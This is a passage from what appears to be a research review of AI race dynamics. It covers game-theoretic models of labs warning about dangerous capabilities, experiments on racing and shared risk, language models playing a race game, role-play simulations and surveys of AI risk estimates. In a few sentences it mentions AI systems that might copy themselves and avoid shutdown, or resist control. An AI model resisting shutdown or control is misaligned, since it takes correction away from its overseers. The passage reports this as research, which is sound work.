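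In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after some fraction *x* of warnings, and *x* must keep the advanced share at exactly 60%. This requires 0.7(4 − 3*x*) = 1.5 × 0.3(4 − *x*), so *x* = 60.61%.

At that rate, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%, so 79% of dangerous findings remain secret overall. A laboratory with a publishing cost of 3 would publish evidence of danger if it were less advanced, but would keep the same evidence secret if it were advanced.

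### When rewards for warning backfire

In the example, defenders' response to a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as fewer than 75% of them lead a rival to speed up. The table uses Ding's formulas to show the effect of increasing the outside reward for warning. Without warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%.

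| Outside reward | Total return from warning | Evaluations that lead to a public warning | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 4.2% | 60.61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 5.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without an outside reward, a laboratory publishes only to protect itself from an accident, which in this example would mean a loss of 25. The defenders' response is worth 3% of that, or 0.75. If the rival speeds up, the added danger increases the laboratory's expected loss by 4% of 25, or 1, and an advanced laboratory also loses part of its lead. It publishes only if the expected benefit exceeds these expected losses. The same accident threatens everyone else, so a warning that makes the laboratory safer makes the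 others safer too. Ding proves that this holds regardless of the exact numbers, provided the accident is shared. The result could fail if a warning mainly protected the laboratory's own users while the acceleration endangered other people.

(With no reward, the example also has an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would treat any warning as a sure sign of an advanced laboratory. Ding considers this less plausible, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain from breaking the silence.)

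An outside reward weakens this safeguard because the laboratory receives it even if the warning does more harm than good. Ding counts publicity as well as money as a reward, which is relevant to Sam Altman's description of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model as "fear-based marketing".

A small reward helps in the example, because the laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best reward is 1.725. If the reward is above 4.2, the world would be safer if nobody could issue public warnings. By Ding's formula, any reward would increase the risk if the laboratory's own loss from an accident were 140 or more instead of 25.

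An observer who checked that the warnings were accurate and came from the usual mix of laboratories would not notice the damage. Advanced laboratories issue 60% of the warnings in every row of the table except the last, where they issue 61%. A larger reward would lead more of them to warn, but the rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters just enough of them to keep the share almost constant. Rosenstock describes a different way for rewards to backfire, in which people learn to produce the signal without the thing it is supposed to indicate. For example, when colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras. Ding's warnings, by contrast, all remain true, and the harm comes from the rival's reaction.

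Compulsory publication would not solve the problem. Advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, so 70% of warnings would come from them and the rival would speed up every time. In the example, the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

### Warning defenders in confidence

A laboratory could instead tell defenders privately. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to organisations that can respond. The proposal draws loosely on cybersecurity, where researchers often report a flaw privately so that others can fix it before the public hears of it.

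Ding adds a confidential channel like this to the case in which public warning brings a return of 4. The rival never sees the confidential reports, but they also reach fewer defenders, so each report lowers the accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3 and brings the laboratory a return of 3.75.

An advanced laboratory that reports in confidence gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3*x*, where *x* is the share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up. If *x* were above 8.33%, advanced laboratories would report only in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If *x* were below 8.33%, every laboratory that reported would do so in public, and the rival would want to speed up every time. The rate therefore settles at 8.33%. Advanced laboratories now report 31% of their dangerous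 findings, about two thirds of those in public, and less advanced laboratories report 33%, all in public.

| Channels available | Public warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 60.61% | −0.024 |
| Confidential only | None issued | −0.125 |
| Both | 8.33% | −0.159 |

Using both channels reduces risk more than six times as much as using public warnings alone. Most of the reduction still comes from public warnings, which reach more defenders and now seldom provoke the rival. Laboratories might also settle into using only the confidential channel, as in the middle row. If both channels carry the same outside reward, raising that reward no longer increases the rate of acceleration, because the difference between the channels stays at 0.25.

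These results require the channel to be secret from rivals, which may be hard to arrange. O'Brien and colleagues want the system to give AI developers, as well as the government, an overview of dangerous capabilities. Developers may be among the best-placed defenders, but an advanced laboratory would want to hide its progress from them because they are also its competitors.

### Could a warning slow the rival down?

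Ding's rival can keep its pace or speed up, but it cannot slow down. A more serious warning can stop it from speeding up. If confirmation of the danger added 4 to the penalty for speeding up instead of 3, the 60% threshold would rise to 70% and the rival would keep to its plan. However, this added penalty depends on marginal risk, because it measures how much more dangerous the rival's own acceleration becomes. A warning about a danger that would be just as great whatever the rival did would add nothing to the penalty, so the only news that could affect the rival's choice would be that the sender may be ahead.

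In the original worked example, a warning that raised both developers' estimates from 0.2 to 0.5 could make mutual restraint possible. A confidential report to defenders can't do this, because the rival never hears it. A laboratory that wants others to fix a weakness may do best to keep the warning from its rivals. If it wants its rivals to slow down, it has to warn them, preferably in public so that each knows the others have heard. But that publicity risks the acceleration that Ding describes.

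The model also has only one rival, which makes a single decision and cannot issue warnings. With several rivals, a public warning would reach more competitors that might speed up, and the others might then speed up too out of fear. The model does not cover states either. Patell and Guest warn that a state that learns a rival is ahead might attack it, even at the risk of nuclear war.

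## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises

Researchers study how people respond to danger in practice by paying volunteers to play games like these, telling each group a different level of danger, and comparing their choices. Most players are students or people recruited online, playing for small sums. But an experimenter can change the stated danger while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with real companies.

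### An AI race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The 340 who finished each played a company racing against one other player. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

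A winner who had played unsafe could still lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds they had played unsafe. For a winner who had always played unsafe, this probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the few points earned along the way. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The table gives the expected points for a player that makes the same choice in every round of a race of average length, which is nine rounds.

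| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If players had to pick one option and stick to it, this race would be a stag hunt at the two higher risk levels. At the 10% risk level, even the pair as a whole does slightly better by playing unsafe.

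The players hardly responded to the risk. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference between the 10% group and the others was no longer statistically significant.

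One reason may be that a little unsafe play was unlikely to cause a setback, whatever the maximum risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival that always plays safe will win, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. Players therefore still had the temptation motive even at the highest risk.

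The rival's behaviour mattered more than the stated risk. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. It is clearest in rounds after both sides had played safe, when players who were behind took more risks. Even there, the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

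Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measure of risk preference did not predict who would play unsafe.

### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues model a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. As in the experiment, safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones may suffer a setback that destroys their own gains. If setbacks are very likely, safe development prevails without regulation. If they are very unlikely, unsafe development is better for both society and the developer. Between these extremes, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. Society gains from regulating safety only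 in this middle range.

Domingos and Han adapted the model to their experiment by using four strategies. One always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts safe and the other unsafe. When developers reliably copy successful strategies, always playing unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, and the model predicts 99% unsafe play. At 60%, starting unsafe and then copying does best, and predicted unsafe play is 98%. At 90%, starting safe and then copying does best, and predicted unsafe play falls to 2%.

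Real players were far less sensitive than that. To match their behaviour, Domingos and Han had to make the simulated developers switch strategies at random more often and respond only weakly to payoffs. At the best-fitting setting, when a developer compares itself with another that earns ten points more, it copies the other only 52% of the time, barely above chance. A model with this much noise can reproduce the averages, but that is not evidence that people reasoned about the risk.

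### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by having each play this game against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and people 56%.

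Five of the models also have published averages for each risk level, based on only ten races each. The table shows these averages alongside the human figures and the evolutionary prediction.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model, reliable copying | 99% | 98% | 2% |
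| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, and did so more steadily than people did. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The two OpenAI models did not respond steadily to risk.

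Human players also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues used a program that found eleven common patterns of play, though about 13% of the individual records fitted none of them. Human play appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's play fell into two. A simple classifier that saw only the first five rounds correctly identified 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's games but only 33% of the human ones, because different people played like different models.

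In some races, the models' instructions described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the willingness to gamble that Domingos and Han had measured before the race made almost no difference to their play.

Models may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but its expected payoffs were right only 17% of the time, and it often lost track of the state of the race. (Human participants had to pass a test before they could play.) A model that looks cautious may therefore be reacting to the word "unsafe" instead of weighing the danger. These problems make language models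 poor substitutes for people in tests of whether a warning would work.

### When everyone shares the loss

In this race, a setback hits only the winner, however reckless both players have been, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Other experiments do include a shared loss, but researchers designed most of them to study climate change, and nobody in them can win a prize by getting ahead.

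In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reused the 90% version, most groups missed the target. Even at 90%, only about half the groups reached it.

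The low success rate at 10% risk is unsurprising, because players keep more on average if nobody pays. A player who pays a fair share of €20 towards a successful fund keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, the same €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%.

At a 90% risk of loss, reaching the target is worth five times as much as doing nothing, and the game is a stag hunt. No player has enough money to reach €120 alone, so anyone who expects the others to pay nothing should pay nothing too. In the groups that failed at this risk level, all the players knew the danger and knew that the others knew it. This fits the formal result that agreement about a shared risk can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

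Communication helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar ten-round game played with Australian dollars. If a group missed the target, its players lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, the same average loss as a 90% chance of losing it all. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Neither was binding, but nine groups out of ten reached the known target of $120.

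Communication can help even a group that has started badly. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made the choices for the first three rounds, so that three of the six players paid the maximum and the other three paid nothing. When the players began choosing for themselves, those who had paid nothing, and so had more money left, continued to give much less. But if players could make pledges, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and groups avoided catastrophe much more often.

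*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that sharing feelings and expectations helped cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind, but did not sway committed free riders. In an AI race, talk might likewise reassure developers that already want to hold back, but not persuade the others.

### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

The players in these games knew exactly how much effort would keep them safe, whereas AI developers do not know how far they can go before the danger becomes serious. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about where a threshold lies with uncertainty about how bad it would be to cross it.

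In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips, costing €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. They then contributed once.

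In one version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, a spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both at random after the students had contributed. Each version had ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
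| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss did not significantly affect cooperation, but not knowing the threshold caused it to collapse. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four reduced the chance of catastrophe to between 80% and 93%, but it still occurred in all four.

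The difference comes from marginal risk. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone else contributes their share, a player who contributes nothing saves €6 but triggers the catastrophe and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, and the group of ten gains €2 in total. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group would benefit if everyone bought them, but no player gains by buying one alone. The uncertain threshold therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average loss and the average threshold are the same.

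The students also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. About four in five contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged when the threshold was known. In a questionnaire, students said they had used proposals to encourage the others to give more. Baliga and Sjöström likewise found that talk did not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

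### How precise a warning would have to be

If an uncertain threshold is the problem, better science might solve it by narrowing the range where the threshold could lie. Suppose the threshold in this game could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide. Each chip in that range is then worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. This covers the €1 cost of an expensive chip only if *w* is below about 16. With a wider range, each player would rather leave the expensive chips to others.

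*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was 100 chips wide, and that narrowing it to 30 or 20 chips did not change this. Four in ten groups avoided catastrophe when the range was 10 chips wide, from 145 to 155, and eight in ten did when the threshold was known exactly.

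The players in that experiment knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, but a real warning is more likely to arrive after people have settled into a pattern. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 40 groups of six people at the University of Western Australia. In three of the four versions of the game, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a narrower range.

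| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The results for a known and an unknown threshold confirm the earlier finding. The wide warning had no statistically significant effect. The narrow one significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30% to 70% in the last column could have been due to chance.

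Even with the narrow warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 ($22 per player) that would have removed all danger. A group that contributed the average of $124 still faced about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. But these experiments suggest that once players believe a catastrophe would be bad enough to be worth avoiding, learning more about its size adds little. Learning which actions would cause it would help more. For AI, that would mean evidence about the capabilities at which a system becomes hard to control, though it may be impossible to get evidence that is precise enough.

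Cooperation on AI could be harder than in these games, because AI may have no single sharp threshold and an AI company can gain from beating its rivals. But companies have years to watch each other and negotiate, while the Magdeburg students exchanged proposals once.

### Playing at being companies and states

Simulation exercises let people try almost anything, including spying and breaking their word. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, 8 to 12 players split into four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among possible technologies and chooses up to two other actions. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others'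 and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome. When a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

Theft was among the most common events. Teams broke into each other's computers to take research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. States also bribed researchers and used other traditional espionage. The success of a team that relied on secret research often depended on how well it could hack others and defend itself. In most of the formal models, developers cannot steal a rival's lead. If theft is possible, secrecy protects a lead less well, and part of what a developer spends on getting ahead also helps its competitors.

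Teams' secret actions often contradicted their public statements. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signed a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret.

Agreements made late in the game usually failed. Under time pressure, the two states seldom found terms that satisfied both, and when they did sign an agreement, one side often broke it. Some games ended in cyberattacks or military conflict, as the side losing the race used force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Teams had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over many simulated years and agreed on strict checks.

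Attention to the danger could also fade. Some governments took strong action on AI safety early in a game and then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments might become complacent in the same way, until an accident gets their attention again.

Probably few of these teams raced simply because they didn't know about the risks, since in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. But the rules gave each team its own conditions for victory, and a simulated catastrophe had no real consequences for the players. Their willingness to race may therefore reflect how people play games as much as how they would run a company.

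The sessions also made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war between states. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, such a guarantee would reduce enmity because losing the race would be less bad.

These games are better for showing what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. The three facilitators who supplied the evidence had also designed the game, refereed it and co-written the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied on memory and on some reports to clients. They also built some of their expectations into the rules. For instance, companies usually outpaced governments, but the facilitators had designed the game to produce that result unless governments acted early.

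Players came mostly through personal contacts, and many already cared about AI risk. Facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to run many sessions under the same rules, vary only what teams heard about the danger, and count how often the teams raced.

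## Surveys of perceived risk and experiments in changing it

In the laboratory games, the experimenters told players the chance of disaster. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate it, and surveys of AI researchers, forecasters and the public show that their estimates differ enormously. A few randomised experiments have tested whether a message can change people's minds. There is much less evidence about the executives and officials whose estimates matter most in a race.

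### How far estimates differ

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers.

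Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people invited but declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it used four different wordings, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This suggests that the exact wording made little difference, but it does not show how the 86% of invitees who did not respond would have answered.

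Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers name their worries in their own words, in which only 3% were most worried about existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harm that AI is already doing.

More recent surveys also cover smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of predicting world events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table compares the survey's medians with those from a tournament FRI held in 2022. In both, a catastrophe means that at least about a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

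| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (2022) | 3% | 0.38% | – |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.13% | – |
| The same, if AI progress is slow until 2030 (2026) | 2% | – | – |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid until 2030 (2026) | 10% | – | – |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 (2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

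In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario, so information about AI capabilities may change perceived risk even if nobody learns anything new about how AI systems go wrong. A company that discovers its rival is further ahead than it thought could therefore become more afraid of both the technology and the rival.

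Estimates also depend heavily on how a disaster is defined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. A loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe in this survey, which helps explain why its results sound far more alarming than the panel's. When the experts assumed that people took practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

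*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models given the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More reasoning barely changed the results. The estimates vary much less than researchers' do, but the models were trained on much the same human writing, so the similarity of their estimates is weak evidence about the danger.

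### Eight weeks of argument

FRI has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk to see whether they would persuade each other. In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters exchanged arguments from June to October and had incentives to be persuasive. The table shows how far apart the experts and superforecasters still were at the end. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had too little time to absorb the case for concern, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

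FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive debate in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and a peer-reviewed version in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, including AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%.

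The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

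| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policymakers' response as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Estimating the risk of catastrophe includes guessing how people will respond to it, so those who warn of the risk can lower their own estimates when others heed the warning.

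The two groups understood each other's arguments well. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

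The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people miserable, and concerned participants saw a 40% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what participants could learn by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group had found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to such a demonstration. The concerned participants would be less worried if 2030 arrived without one. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

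That average takes into account how likely people thought the event was, so an unlikely event could change their views by more if it happened. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, Rosenberg and colleagues compare the more informative questions to one with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. Even strong evidence might therefore leave a sceptic's estimate far below the concerned group's.

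Many participants would also change their minds if their peers did. They may simply follow the people around them, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take their peers' shift as a sign of surprising new evidence.

### Does it matter that they still disagree?

How much this disagreement matters depends on how bad the participants think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. By the earlier threshold formula, if the rival holds back and the risk is the concerned group's 20%, restraint is the better choice when catastrophe is at least 4 times as bad as winning is good. At the sceptics' 0.12%, catastrophe must be about 830 times as bad.

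People who care a great deal about human survival may accept even the second figure. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. Rivals might therefore agree to slow down without agreeing on the probability, as long as they all thought extinction was bad enough. A developer that mainly fears losing its investment would need a much higher estimate.

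In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, readers drew different lessons from the deadlock. One suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it is predicting something without historical precedent. Another agreed, but replied that a complicated argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

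AI has progressed faster since the tournament than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. They expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But a forecaster's accuracy about the speed of progress does not establish their accuracy about the danger.

The debate also provides little evidence about undecided people. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded. None of the participants stood to lose a company or an election by changing their minds.

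### Is it a matter of what experts have read?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers the more hopeful explanation that many experts have never encountered the main arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about 9% of whom worked on AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control.

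Experts who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers know their own field's vocabulary. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

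Field also tested whether reading about AI risk makes experts more concerned. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news story about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news story. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It is still the most direct evidence on whether a short warning changes experts' minds, and it offers little support for the idea that it does.

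### What the public wants in the United States and China

In FRI's survey, members of the public thought a major AI accident was only about half as likely as experts did. But they are gloomier than experts about AI in general. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 33% of AI practitioners.

The best comparison between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including about 2,000 in each of these two. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

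Across all seven countries, people chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was strong in the United States, while in China it was in the same direction but small enough that it could be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the United States and China, the two countries whose governments would have to agree on a slower pace.

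People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, as advocates of warnings would hope. But well-educated, well-paid people in professional or managerial jobs, who probably resemble decision-makers more than the average respondent does, cared less about safety relative to innovation. The questions were about AI at work, in policing and in war, so the answers do not show how either public would weigh the risk of extinction.

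Fear of AI can also go with support for an arms race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps fear makes people who think a technology is dangerous want their own side to have it. The result is only a correlation, so it cannot show which belief came first.

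In the United States, survey answers about the AI race depend heavily on the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country leading the world in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered words instead of numbers in June 2026, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many Americans evidently want to win the race but would still give up some speed for safety.

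Knowing more about AI may not make people more supportive of restraint. In RAND's survey, the Americans most familiar with AI applications attached the most importance to American leadership, even after RAND controlled for education, age and sex.

### Experiments with messages

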